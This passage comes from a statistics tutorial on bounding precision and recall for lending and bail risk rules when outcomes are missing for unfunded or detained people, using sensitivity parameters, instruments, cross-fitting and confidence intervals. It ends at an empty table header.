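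Because every assumption sets a lower and an upper limit, a lender can combine several by keeping the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If the lower limit then exceeds the upper one, at least one assumption is false.

### Multiples of the funded rate

The nonparametric outcome bounds used so far correspond to

$$(\underline{\Gamma}-1)\,\mu_1(x) \;\le\; \delta(x) \;\le\; (\overline{\Gamma}-1)\,\mu_1(x)$$

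These limits grow with the funded rate. With an upper Γ of 2, the unseen rate can be as high as 10% in a safe cell with a funded rate of 5%, and as high as 40% in a risky cell with a funded rate of 20%. A fixed limit of 10 points on δ would allow unseen rates of up to 15% and 30%, which are three times the funded rate in the safe cell but only one and a half times in the risky one.

Credit analysts have long used a similar method called reject inference, which assigns outcomes to refused applicants so that a model can use the whole pool. Rambachan and colleagues describe a common version as a coarse adjustment to the default rate of accepted applicants. An analyst might assume, for instance, that refused applicants default 1.5 times as often. The bounds replace this single multiplier with a range and apply it to the default rate for each kind of record instead of the overall average.

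According to Rambachan and colleagues, a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues similarly evaluated a risk tool under several assumptions about how much the rate of missed hearings might differ between detained and released defendants.

The usual argument for a lower Γ of 1 is that officers use information that is not in the file to turn away risky people. This covers refusals, but some applicants are unfunded because they declined the loan. Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which the bank funded about a third. An application counted as funded only if the bank approved it and the applicant accepted the terms. They note that applicants may decline because a competitor has made them an offer. Such people could well be safer than their files suggest, which would make δ(x) negative.

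A lender that knows which applicants turned down a loan can set separate limits for them. Suppose that of group A's 200 unfunded flagged applicants, the lender refused 150 and the other 50 turned the loan down. With multiples of 1 to 2 for the refused applicants and 0.5 to 1 for those who turned the loan down, the number of unseen defaulters is between 30 + 5 and 60 + 10. Precision is then between 55/300 and 90/300, or 0.183 and 0.30, instead of 0.20 to 0.333.

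Multiples also fail where the funded default rate is zero or missing. If the lender funded 30 applicants with a certain record and all of them repaid, any multiple of their default rate is zero, so the range for unfunded applicants with that record shrinks to the single value zero. Yet if the true default rate were 5%, all 30 would repay about one time in five. If the lender never funds a certain kind of applicant, there is no rate to multiply, and the lender must use either the worst case or a rate from similar applicants.

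### A second outcome observed for everyone

A refused loan applicant may still have a credit card, and a credit bureau will record whether they default on it. Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of record a proxy outcome. They cite mortgage research that uses defaults on other credit, and medical research that uses untested patients' later health to infer whether they had the disease.

Let γ₁(x) be the share of funded applicants with record x whose card outcome matches their loan outcome, and let m₀(x) be the card default rate among unfunded applicants with that record. If the two outcomes would match equally often among unfunded applicants, then

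$$|1-\gamma_1(x)-m_0(x)| \;\le\; P(Y^*=1\mid D=0,\ X=x) \;\le\; 1-|\gamma_1(x)-m_0(x)|$$

Subtracting μ₁(x) from each end gives the limits on δ(x).

Suppose that card and loan outcomes match for 90% of group A's funded flagged applicants, and that 60 of the 200 unfunded ones defaulted on a card. If the match rate is the same for the unfunded applicants, 20 of the 200 are mismatches. If all 20 defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, 40 of the 200 would have defaulted on the loan. If all 20 paid the card but would have defaulted on the loan, the number is 80. The unseen default rate is therefore between 0.20 and 0.40, which in this example is exactly 1 to 2 times the funded rate.

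The assumption of equal matching needs care because the match rate depends on how common default is. Suppose 70% of people who would default on the loan also default on a card, as do 5% of people who would repay the loan. If 20% of people would default on the loan, the outcomes match for 0.14 + 0.76, or 90%. If 60% would default, they match for only 0.42 + 0.38, or 80%. The card default rate in this second population would be 44%, so the formula with a match rate of 90% would put the loan default rate between 0.34 and 0.54. The true rate of 0.60 is outside this range, even though the card is as good a proxy for the second population as for the first.

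If the lender instead assumed that the 70% and 5% also hold for the people it refused, it could calculate the unseen rate exactly, as (0.44 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 0.60. But this assumption is stronger, and the lender can't check it.

The formula can also give false precision. If no unfunded applicant had defaulted on a card, every mismatch would be someone who paid the card but would have defaulted on the loan. A match rate of 90% would then give an unseen default rate of exactly 0.10. That figure is just the mismatch rate among funded applicants, and the card data would add almost nothing to it.

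Two practical problems are specific to lending. People without a credit card have no proxy outcome, and a lender's refused applicants probably include many of them. Refusal may also affect the proxy. For example, someone who is refused a loan to pay off card debt may fall behind on the card as a result.

### Random assignment of loan officers

If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, each officer's applications in a cell have the same true default rate, apart from chance. Suppose one officer funds 90% of their applications in a cell, and 18% of their applications there are funded and default. The true rate is at least 0.18 and at most 0.28, the rate if all of the unfunded 10% would have defaulted. If a second officer funds 40% of their applications in the same cell, and 6% are funded and default, that officer's cases alone put the rate between 0.06 and 0.66. Both ranges describe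 the same rate, so it must be in their intersection, 0.18 to 0.28.

For officer z, let λ_z(x) be the share of applicants with record x who were funded and defaulted, and κ_z(x) the share who were not funded. Rambachan and colleagues, building on work by Manski, give the limits

$$\max_z \frac{\lambda_z(x)-\mu_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)} \;\le\; \delta(x) \;\le\; \min_z \frac{\lambda_z(x)+\kappa_z(x)-\mu_1(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

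If the two officers in the example had equal piles, together they funded 65% of the cell, and 12% of the cell was funded and defaulted. The default rate among the funded is therefore 0.12/0.65, or 0.185. For the cell's true default rate to be between 0.18 and 0.28, the rate among the unfunded 35% must be between 0.171 and 0.457, which is 0.93 to 2.48 times the funded rate. The lender has estimated a range for Γ from its own records instead of choosing one.

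In this design, the officer is an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. New York City's bail courts come close to meeting this condition. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) explains that supervising judges assign bail judges to courtrooms and shifts on a rotating calendar, and most defendants are arraigned shortly after arrest, so neither police nor defendants can easily predict who will hear a case. Joint tests of whether defendants' characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was were not statistically significant (p = 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants).

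Bail judges also make only one decision, which limits the other ways they could affect whether a defendant returns to court. A loan officer may also set the loan's interest rate and size, both of which can affect default. A lender that lets officers set terms therefore can't attribute the differences in their default rates entirely to which applicants they funded.

The limits can sometimes expose such a failure. If a third officer funded half of the cell, and 30% of the whole cell both received funding and defaulted, the true rate would be at least 0.30, which contradicts the first officer's maximum of 0.28. Unless the contradiction is due to chance, either the assignment was not random or the officers affected defaults through something other than their funding decisions.

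Sampling noise matters more as the number of officers grows. The highest of many noisy lower limits tends to be too high and the lowest of many noisy upper limits too low, which makes the range too narrow. Rambachan and colleagues use smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum, which are easier to estimate well. For p officers and a smoothing parameter α, each approximation differs from the exact limit on the overall default rate by at most log(p)/α. Both approximation errors narrow the range, so a cautious analyst would widen it by this margin at each end. With α = 100, the margin is 0.007 for two officers and 0.056 for 268.

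### Limits on how hidden factors affected the decision

Much of the research on unobserved confounding makes assumptions about the decision instead of the outcome. These assumptions limit how much the chance of funding can differ between people with the same file who would default and those who would repay. Three models are common.

The marginal sensitivity model compares the odds of funding for applicants with record x and true outcome y to the odds for everyone with record x, and limits the ratio to between 1/Λ and Λ:

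$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{P(D=1\mid x,y)\,/\,P(D=0\mid x,y)}{P(D=1\mid x)\,/\,P(D=0\mid x)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

By Bayes' rule, the middle term equals the share of funded applicants who have outcome y divided by the share of unfunded applicants who do. For y = 1 (default), setting Λ = 2 limits the default rate among unfunded applicants to between half and twice the rate among funded applicants.

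Rosenbaum's model, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, compares would-be defaulters directly with would-be repayers and limits the ratio of their odds of funding to between 1/R and R. (Rosenbaum's own letter is Γ, which already has another meaning here.) Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on the odds of default:

$$\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{\mu_1(x)}{1-\mu_1(x)} \;\le\; \frac{\mu_0(x)}{1-\mu_0(x)} \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{\mu_1(x)}{1-\mu_1(x)}$$

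Here μ₀(x) is the unseen default rate. With an odds ratio of 2, a funded rate of 0.20 (odds of 0.25) becomes an unseen rate of 0.333 (odds of 0.5), and a funded rate of 0.05 becomes 0.095. Γ = 2 would instead give 0.40 and 0.10. In general, under a bound of R on the odds ratio, the unseen rate is at most R/(1 + (R − 1)μ₁) times the funded rate μ₁. This multiple is close to R when default is rare and much smaller when default is common.

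Partial c-dependence uses probabilities instead of odds. It assumes that learning someone's true outcome would change their chance of funding by at most c. The lender funded a third of group A's flagged applicants, so with c = 0.1, would-be defaulters had a 23.3% to 43.3% chance of funding. Since 20 of them got loans, there were 46 to 86 in total, including 26 to 66 among the 200 unfunded applicants.

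| Assumption | Unseen rate where the funded rate is 0.20 | Unseen rate where the funded rate is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Γ from 0.5 to 2 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.025 to 0.10 |
| Marginal sensitivity, Λ = 2 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.025 to 0.10 |
| Rosenbaum, R = 2 | 0.111 to 0.333 | 0.026 to 0.095 |
| c-dependence, c = 0.1 | 0.131 to 0.329 | 0.029 to 0.078 |

The two columns are group A's flagged and unflagged applicants. The c-dependence row also depends on the funding rates, which are 1/3 and 5/7.

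The first two rows match only because default is fairly rare. If 70% of funded applicants default, multiples of 0.5 to 2 allow any unseen default rate from 0.35 to 1. The marginal sensitivity model with Λ = 2 also applies these multiples to the repayment rate, so it allows only 0.40 to 0.85.

Rambachan and colleagues prove that Rosenbaum's model with ratio R implies outcome bounds with multiples 1/R and R. For a yes-or-no outcome, those bounds are wider than necessary, as the table shows, so an analyst who wants the narrowest range should use the odds formula. For group A's recall, an odds ratio between 1 and 2 gives a range of 0.577 to 0.712, while multiples between 1 and 2 give 0.571 to 0.741.

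These models suit analysts who know a lot about the decision. If officers followed a written policy and could depart from it only in a few cases, the lender might be able to bound how much private information changed anyone's chance of a loan. Rambachan and colleagues caution that it may be hard to reason about how hidden factors affected past decisions by judges, doctors or managers. In lending, the funding decision also combines the bank's choice with the applicant's, and a model of one may not describe the other. Bounding the unseen default rate does not require modeling either choice.

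### Methods that return a single number

Some methods make a stronger assumption to get a single estimate instead of a range. The simplest is to replace the limit with one value, for example by assuming that the odds of default among unfunded applicants are exactly twice the funded odds in every cell. Group A's recall is then 0.663. Analysts usually repeat the calculation for a few values. Rambachan and colleagues object that these values may not cover every possibility consistent with what the analyst believes. In particular, they exclude every case where the odds ratio differs between cells, and those cases produce the highest and lowest recall.

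The 2017 paper that named the selective labels problem proposed contraction, a method that uses the cases of the most lenient decision maker. Suppose the lender randomly assigned 1,000 applicants to its most lenient officer, who funded 900. The lender wants to know how a rule that funds only 700 would have performed. Contraction starts with the 900 funded applicants and removes the 200 that the rule rates as riskiest. If 90 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the estimated failure rate is 90/1,000, or 9% of all applicants.

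This is exact if the rule would also have refused the 100 applicants whom the officer refused. Suppose instead that it would have funded 40 of them and the 660 safest of the officer's borrowers, 80 of whom defaulted. The rule's true failure rate is then between 8% and 12%, depending on how many of those 40 applicants would have defaulted. Contraction replaces them with the next 40 borrowers on the rule's list, 10 of whom defaulted, which gives an estimate of 9%. Rambachan and colleagues therefore describe the method as choosing one point from the range of possible values.

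The failure rate also isn't enough to calculate recall, because it counts the defaulters whom the rule misses but not those it catches. If the overall default rate is between 0.18 and 0.28, a failure rate of 0.09 means recall is between 0.50 and 0.68.

Arnold and colleagues extrapolate instead. They plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, fit a line or curve through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For the two loan officers above, the default rate among funded applicants is 0.06/0.40 = 15% for the officer who funds 40% and 0.18/0.90 = 20% for the one who funds 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 21% at full funding. That is within the range of 18% to 28% implied by random assignment alone, but many other curves through the same two points also give values in that range.

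New York has much more data to fit, with 268 judges and 595,186 cases. Arnold and colleagues tried three kinds of curve in their 2022 study. The table shows the resulting estimates of the share of all defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if released. It also shows worst-case bounds on that share, which are calculated without using differences between judges.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
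|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 0.204 to 0.437 | 0.231 to 0.536 |
| Straight line | 0.338 | 0.400 |
| Quadratic curve | 0.319 | 0.394 |
| Local linear fit | 0.346 | 0.436 |

The chosen curve must be accurate near a release rate of 100%, where there are few or no judges. Arnold and colleagues checked this with a risk prediction that they could calculate for every defendant, released or not. Extrapolating from released defendants came close to the true average prediction for both groups, although the 95% confidence interval for the local linear fit narrowly excluded the true average for white defendants. This is reassuring, but the prediction uses only recorded characteristics, so the check can't show whether the curve is also accurate when risk depends on information that only the judges had.

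In that study, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants after adjustment for court and time. Under the local linear fit, 4.2 of these points come from judges treating defendants with the same misconduct potential differently, and under the other two curves, 5.4 points do. Given the local linear estimate for white defendants, the disparity would be zero only if the share of Black defendants who would commit misconduct were 0.516. That share is within the worst-case bounds, so those bounds alone cannot rule out a disparity of zero. But bounds based on judges who release 80% of defendants put the disparity between 2 and 9 points, and bounds at a release rate of 90% put it between 4 and 7. The finding that a disparity exists therefore does not depend on extrapolation.

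Arnold and colleagues (2021) report that the algorithm they studied had a 7.9-point gap in recommended release, about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. They report a gap of 6.7 points for a simpler regression model.

Their most recent paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), applies the method to risk scores. In the September 2024 draft, a conventional model trained on released defendants gives Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting the model for the missing outcomes reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed this gap. To remove the gap, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had to adjust the model's inputs, such as prior convictions, which differed by race even among defendants with the same misconduct potential. New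 York released more than 70% of defendants, so missing outcomes may matter more for disparities at a lender that funds only a third of its applicants.

### Is the choice of Γ arbitrary?

The records do not determine Γ, so an analyst could choose whatever value supports the preferred conclusion. Where there is random assignment, it solves this problem by producing limits from data. Elsewhere, analysts have three partial solutions.

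One is benchmarking, which uses a recorded variable to judge how strong an unrecorded one might be. The lender pretends that it did not record the variable and calculates the gap that this would have created. For a variable S, with W standing for the rest of the record, the benchmark is

$$\Gamma_S(w) = \frac{E[\mu_1(w,S)\mid D=0,\ W=w]}{E[\mu_1(w,S)\mid D=1,\ W=w]}$$

In the earlier credit score example, applying each band's funded default rate to its unfunded applicants gives 10 expected defaulters in the middling band and 70 in the poor band. Together they make up 40% of group A's 200 unfunded flagged applicants, twice the funded default rate of 20%. Leaving out the credit score would therefore have created a twofold gap between the funded and unfunded rates. A lender that believes its officers' interviews are less informative than a credit score, once everything else in the file is known,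 has a reason to set the upper Γ at 2 or below.

The benchmark is reliable only if that comparison holds. Officers may learn something in an interview, such as a coming redundancy, that predicts default better than anything on file. The benchmark can also understate a variable's strength when the file contains related variables. If the file also listed missed payments, which closely track the credit score, removing the score alone would create almost no gap, and the benchmark would be close to 1. Removing related variables together gives a fairer figure. The calculation also assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the full record, so it measures only selection on recorded variables.

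Another answer is to report results for several values of Γ. Rambachan and colleagues do this for a credit score at the Australian bank. With the lower Γ fixed at 1, the score's mean squared error is 0.143 when the upper Γ is 1, and between 0.138 and 0.182 when it is 2. They also report the area under the curve, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. It is 0.637 at an upper Γ of 1 and between 0.575 and 0.705 at 1.5. A score with no information would get 0.5, so this score remains informative at that level of confounding.

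For group A, with the lower Γ again fixed at 1, the results are:

| Upper Γ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.632 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 to 0.267 | 0.600 to 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.333 | 0.571 to 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.467 | 0.522 to 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.20 to 0.733 | 0.444 to 0.863 |

A reader who disagrees with the lender's choice can find their own value in the table. The whole table uses a lower Γ of 1, so an analyst who doubts that value should vary it too.

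The third answer is to report the breakdown value, the largest Γ at which a conclusion still holds. Suppose the lender claims its rule catches at least half of the would-be defaulters in group A. The lowest recall for an upper multiple Γ is 60/(85 + 10Γ), which is at least 0.5 as long as Γ is no more than 3.5. Someone who disputes the claim must then argue that the unseen rate could be more than 3.5 times the funded rate, which is a more specific objection than saying Γ is arbitrary.

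Recall is lowest when unfunded flagged applicants default at the same rate as funded flagged ones, and unfunded unflagged applicants default at 3.5 times the rate of funded unflagged ones, or 17.5%. The claim is therefore vulnerable only to hidden risk among unflagged applicants. The credit score benchmark of 2 came from flagged applicants, so the lender would need to repeat it for unflagged ones before using it to judge whether 3.5 is reassuring.

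## Estimating the bounds with cross-fitting

The invented lender could calculate every bound so far by counting, because it recorded only each applicant's group, flag and, in one example, credit band. A real lender records much more, such as income, occupation and credit history, and few of its applicants match on all of it. It therefore has to use a model to predict the default rate among funded applicants with a particular record, and the model's errors carry over into the bounds. A correction term and cross-fitting, a way of splitting the data, together remove most of the resulting bias. The lender can then put a confidence interval around the estimated range.

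### Two functions to estimate

The bounds depend on two functions of the record x:

$$\mu_1(x) = P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1,\ X=x) \qquad\qquad \pi_1(x) = P(D=1 \mid X=x)$$

The first is the funded default rate from the earlier formulas. The second is the chance that the outcome is observed, which here is the chance of funding, so π₀(x) = 1 − π₁(x). Statisticians call these nuisance functions because the analyst needs them only to estimate something else.

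Under nonparametric outcome bounds, the highest overall default rate at record x is

$$\mu_1(x) + (\overline{\Gamma}-1)\,\pi_0(x)\,\mu_1(x)$$

and the lowest rate uses the lower Γ instead. The upper bound on precision is the average of this expression over flagged applicants. The obvious way to estimate it is to fit a model for each function, put the predictions into the formula and average the results. This is called a plug-in estimate.

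### Why plug-in estimates are biased

Machine-learning models usually predict new cases better if they pull extreme predictions towards the average, a technique known as regularisation. But the errors this introduces tend to go in one direction, so they don't cancel when the lender adds them up.

In the earlier example of group A's 300 flagged applicants, the middling credit band has 90 funded applicants, of whom 15 defaulted, and 60 unfunded applicants. The poor band has 10 funded applicants, of whom 5 defaulted, and 140 unfunded applicants. A model might predict the middling band's default rate correctly but, with only 10 funded cases in the poor band, pull that band's rate from 50% down to 35%, closer to the overall funded rate of 20%.

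With an upper Γ of 2, the plug-in count of unseen defaulters is then 20 + 98 = 118 instead of 160. The upper bound on precision is 138/300 = 0.46 when it should be 0.60, so the lender would report a range that leaves out values its own assumption allows.

The funded applicants' outcomes are evidence of this error. The model predicts 3.5 defaults among the 10 funded applicants in the poor band, but 5 of them defaulted. The band has 14 unfunded applicants for each funded one, so a shortfall of 1.5 defaults among the funded implies a shortfall of 21 among the unfunded. Adding 21 to the model's figure of 49 gives 70, which is 50% of 140, and doubling the corrected counts in both bands gives 160 again.

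### The corrected value

The general form of this correction gives each applicant a corrected value:

$$\varphi = \mu_1(X) + \frac{D}{\pi_1(X)}\,\big(Y-\mu_1(X)\big)$$

For an unfunded applicant, D is zero and φ is just the model's prediction. For a funded applicant, φ adds the prediction error, scaled up by 1/π₁ because the applicant also represents similar people whose outcomes are missing. With π₁ = 0.25 and μ₁ = 0.20, each funded applicant represents four people:

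| Applicant | Share of applicants | φ | Share × φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, defaulted | 0.05 | 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 | 0.17 |
| Funded, repaid | 0.20 | 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Not funded | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| All | 1 | | 0.20 |

A value of 3.4 or −0.6 is not a probability and means little for one person. Only the average matters, and it equals the true rate of 0.20.

The correction protects the average against errors in the models. The next table keeps the true values at 0.20 and 0.25 but changes what the models predict:

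| Predicted μ₁ | Predicted π₁ | Plug-in estimate of μ₁ | Average of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.225 |

The average of φ is right if either model is right. When both are wrong, it misses by

$$\frac{(\pi_1-\hat\pi_1)(\mu_1-\hat\mu_1)}{\hat\pi_1}$$

where the hats mark predictions. In the last row this is 0.05 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.025, a quarter of the plug-in error. Estimators with this property are called doubly robust.

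The bounds also need π₀μ₁, the share of applicants who are unfunded and would default if they were like their funded counterparts. Rambachan and colleagues derive a corrected value for this product too, which simplifies to

$$\varphi_u = (1-D)\,\mu_1(X) + D\,\frac{\pi_0(X)}{\pi_1(X)}\,\big(Y-\mu_1(X)\big)$$

Its average misses by the same product of errors as φ. Putting the two corrected values into the formula for the highest default rate gives

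$$\varphi + (\overline{\Gamma}-1)\,\varphi_u = DY + \overline{\Gamma}\,\varphi_u$$

This is the counting method of the earlier sections in a new form. It adds the defaults the lender saw to Γ times an estimate of the ones it didn't see. In the example with π₁ = 0.25 and Γ = 2, the sum is 5.8 for a funded defaulter, −1.2 for a funded repayer and 0.4 for an unfunded applicant. Its average is 0.35, which matches a default rate of 20% for a quarter of applicants and 40% for the rest.

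The correction makes the estimates noisier. Each funded applicant in the poor band counts for 14 others, so if 6 of the 10 had defaulted instead of 5, the upper bound on precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. If the chance of funding were 1 in 150, each funded applicant would count for 149 others. Analysts often set a minimum for the predicted π₁ to limit these weights, which brings back some of the bias.

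### Cross-fitting

The correction works only if the prediction errors reflect how well the model predicts for people it was not trained on. A flexible model fits its training data more closely than new data, so its errors there are too small. In the extreme case, a model that memorised its training data would predict every funded applicant's outcome exactly, so all the prediction errors would be zero. The correction would then do nothing, however badly the model predicted for unfunded applicants.

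The solution is to fit the models on some applicants and calculate the corrected values for others. A single split would waste half the data, so cross-fitting rotates which part is held out. *Aggregated Intersection Bounds and Aggregated Minimax Values* (Semenova, 2024) formally defines cross-fitting as dividing the sample at random into K folds of equal size and estimating the nuisance functions for each fold using only the data outside it. Every applicant then contributes a corrected value, calculated from models fitted without that applicant's outcome.

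Rambachan and colleagues measured the combined benefit of the correction and the splitting. In each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they estimated the upper bound on every person's probability of a positive outcome, using multiples of 2/3 and 3/2. They fitted the nuisance functions on one half of the data, then regressed the corrected values on X in the other half. They compared the results with those of an ideal estimator that uses the true nuisance functions.

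With 5,000 people and 500 recorded variables, the corrected estimator's average squared error was 1.9% above the ideal, and a plug-in estimator's was 18.4% above. With 1,000 people the plug-in estimator was competitive, but its error stayed about the same as the sample grew. It used neither the correction nor the splitting, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The fitted models also assumed the correct form for the simulated outcomes, a logistic curve. The plug-in estimator might well do worse on real records, where nobody knows the right form.

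### Precision: an ordinary average

Precision is one of the overall performance measures, so its bounds are simple averages. A lender can estimate them as follows:

1. Choose the lower and upper Γ, and run the rule on every applicant.
2. Divide the applicants at random into K folds, such as five.
3. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, fit a model of default among funded applicants and a model of funding among all applicants.
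4. For each applicant in the fold set aside, use the two models to calculate φ_u, and then DY + Γφ_u for each of the two multiples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the remaining folds.
6. Average the upper values over all flagged applicants to get the upper bound, and the lower values to get the lower bound.
7. For each bound, calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the flagged applicants' values by the square root of their number.

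If the models reproduce the rates in group A's cells, the upper values for flagged applicants with Γ = 2 are 4.2 for the 20 funded defaulters, −0.8 for the 80 funded repayers and 0.4 for the 200 unfunded applicants. They average 100/300, or 0.333, the same as before, with a standard error of 0.067. The lower bound, with Γ = 1, is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.040. The upper bound has the larger standard error because each recorded default adds five to its count (itself and four unseen ones) but only three to the count for the lower bound. A larger upper Γ therefore widens the range and makes its upper end less precise.

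Rambachan and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated bound has two parts. One is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. The other is the product of the errors in the two estimated nuisance functions. If this product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimated lower and upper bounds are jointly normal around the true bounds in large samples. The usual standard errors are then valid without a separate adjustment for estimating the nuisance functions.

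The product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01 and n^(−1/4) is 0.1. Ignoring constants, two models that are each off by a little under 0.1 produce a bias of a little under 0.01. A plug-in estimate has no second error to multiply by, so its model would have to be accurate to 0.01. Flexible methods can often reach n^(−1/4) if the true function is smooth or depends mainly on a few variables, but they can rarely reach 1/√n. One model's error may also shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4) if the other's shrinks fast enough to compensate.

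The theorem requires every kind of applicant to have some minimum chance of funding. It doesn't cover small samples, so Rambachan and colleagues also ran simulations for two other overall measures, mean squared error and accuracy. The standard errors were slightly too small in small samples. In samples of about 1,000 people or more, they were accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true bound close to 95% of the time.

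### Recall and average scores: three folds

Positive-class performance is harder because its bounds come from an optimisation. The linear program needs a lower and an upper limit for each unfunded applicant, and the corrected values are far too noisy to serve as limits. A value of −1.2 would make no sense as a default rate. The lender therefore has to estimate the limits separately, with a smooth function of the record, and Rambachan and colleagues use a third fold for this:

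1. Divide the applicants at random into three folds.
2. On the first fold, fit models for μ₁ and π₁.
3. On the second fold, calculate φ for each applicant with these models and regress it on X. The result, m(x), is a smooth estimate of the funded default rate.
4. On the third fold, let δ for each unfunded applicant range from (lower Γ − 1) × m(x) to (upper Γ − 1) × m(x). For funded applicants, set δ to zero.
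5. Still on the third fold, find the values of δ that give the largest and the smallest value of the ratio below, using the linear program for graded scores.

$$\frac{\sum_i \beta_0(X_i)\,(\varphi_i+\delta_i)}{\sum_i (\varphi_i+\delta_i)}$$

The folds can then swap roles. The regression in step 3 could predict a negative default rate for some records. Doubling a negative rate makes it lower, so the upper limit would fall below the lower one and the program would have no solution. Rambachan and colleagues trimmed the estimated limits to prevent this.

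The convergence result for this estimator is weaker. In the May 2024 version of the paper, which Rambachan (2026) lists as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, the error has the same two parts as before and a third, the typical error of the regression m(x). This third part is not a product of errors, so if the regression is off by 0.03, the bound may be off by a similar amount, even if sampling error is only 0.01. The theorem shows that the estimates converge to the true bounds and gives a worst-case rate, but it doesn't give the estimates' distribution, so it doesn't lead to a confidence interval.

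In simulations, the estimator did better than the theorem guarantees. Rambachan and colleagues estimated bounds on the true positive rate, again with multiples of 2/3 and 3/2 and 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size:

| People | Upper bound: average estimate | Upper: spread | Upper: bias | Lower bound: average estimate | Lower: spread | Lower: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.504 | 0.015 | −0.003 |
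| 1,000 | 0.544 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.504 | 0.010 | −0.004 |
| 2,500 | 0.544 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.504 | 0.007 | −0.003 |

The standard deviation of the estimates across datasets fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The bias was never more than 0.004, but for the lower bound it did not shrink as the sample grew, and at 2,500 people it was nearly half the standard deviation. The bias made the range slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

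Ranges for recall at a cut-off are likely to be wider than these. In this simulation, where about half of the outcomes were observed, the same multiples would allow any recall from about 0.4 to 0.6 for a yes-or-no rule that caught half of the positives. The measure in the table is therefore almost certainly the average score among positives, which varies little if most people's scores are close to 0.5.

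### A standard error for recall

For a yes-or-no rule, the lender doesn't need the third fold or the linear program. The highest recall always takes the upper Γ for flagged applicants and the lower Γ for unflagged ones, so the solution of the optimisation is known in advance. The upper bound is then

$$\overline{R} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad a = E\big[r(X)\,(DY+\overline{\Gamma}\varphi_u)\big], \qquad b = E\big[(1-r(X))\,(DY+\underline{\Gamma}\varphi_u)\big]$$

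Both a and b are averages of the kind that the theorem for overall performance covers, and the noisy corrected values are harmless inside an average. If the product of the nuisance errors is small enough, the estimates of a and b are jointly normal. The delta method, a standard way to get the standard error of a smooth function of averages, then handles the ratio. Small errors in a and b change the ratio by approximately

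$$\frac{(1-\overline{R})\,\Delta a - \overline{R}\,\Delta b}{a+b}$$

The lender can therefore calculate, for each applicant,

$$z_i = \frac{(1-\overline{R})\,a_i - \overline{R}\,b_i}{a+b}$$

where a_i and b_i are the applicant's contributions to the two averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of z divided by √n. For the lower bound, the two multiples swap places.

In group A, with multiples of 1 to 2, recall has a lower bound of 0.571 (standard error 0.071) and an upper bound of 0.741 (standard error 0.055). These standard errors are large for a group of 1,000 people because the estimates depend mainly on the 45 recorded defaults.

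This argument holds only if the limits change smoothly with the nuisance functions. Multiples of μ₁(x) do, as long as they stay away from the cap at 1. Limits that take the highest or lowest of several estimates, such as those from different loan officers, have kinks, so they require other methods.

A similar argument works for graded scores under the same multiples. In the equation for λ, the bound on the average score, everyone with a score above λ gets one multiple and everyone below it gets the other. A small error in λ puts a few people on the wrong side, but their scores are so close to λ that the bound hardly changes. The lender can replace the unknown counts in the equation with averages of corrected values, solve for λ and calculate a standard error as for recall. But if many people share a score equal to λ, the equation has a kink at its solution and the normal approximation fails.

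### Confidence intervals for a range

A confidence interval for precision or recall has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Because some outcomes are missing, even an unlimited sample would give only a range of possible values, and the ends of that range have to be estimated from a finite sample. The simplest interval extends the estimated range by 1.96 standard errors at each end. For group A's precision, this gives 0.20 − 1.96 × 0.040 to 0.333 + 1.96 × 0.067, or 0.12 to 0.46.

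This is more than the lender needs if it wants the interval to contain the true precision, rather than the whole range, with 95% probability. The true value can't be at both ends of the range. If the range is wide and the true value is at the lower end, the interval can in practice miss it only by starting too high, so the lender can allow the full 5% chance of error on that side and add only 1.645 standard errors.

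If the range is narrow, the interval can miss on either side, and the multiplier has to be closer to 1.96. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski published a formula in 2004 that finds the right multiplier C for a 95% interval:

$$\Phi\!\left(C+\frac{\text{width of the range}}{\text{larger standard error}}\right)-\Phi(-C) = 0.95$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For group A's precision, the width is 0.133 and the larger standard error is 0.067, which gives C = 1.65. If the lender had assumed multiples of 1 to 1.1, the width would be 0.013 and C would be 1.83. If it had assumed outcomes were missing at random, the width would be zero and C would be 1.96, as in an ordinary interval.

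| Group A, multiples 1 to 2 | Estimated range | 95% interval, 1,000 applicants | 95% interval, 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
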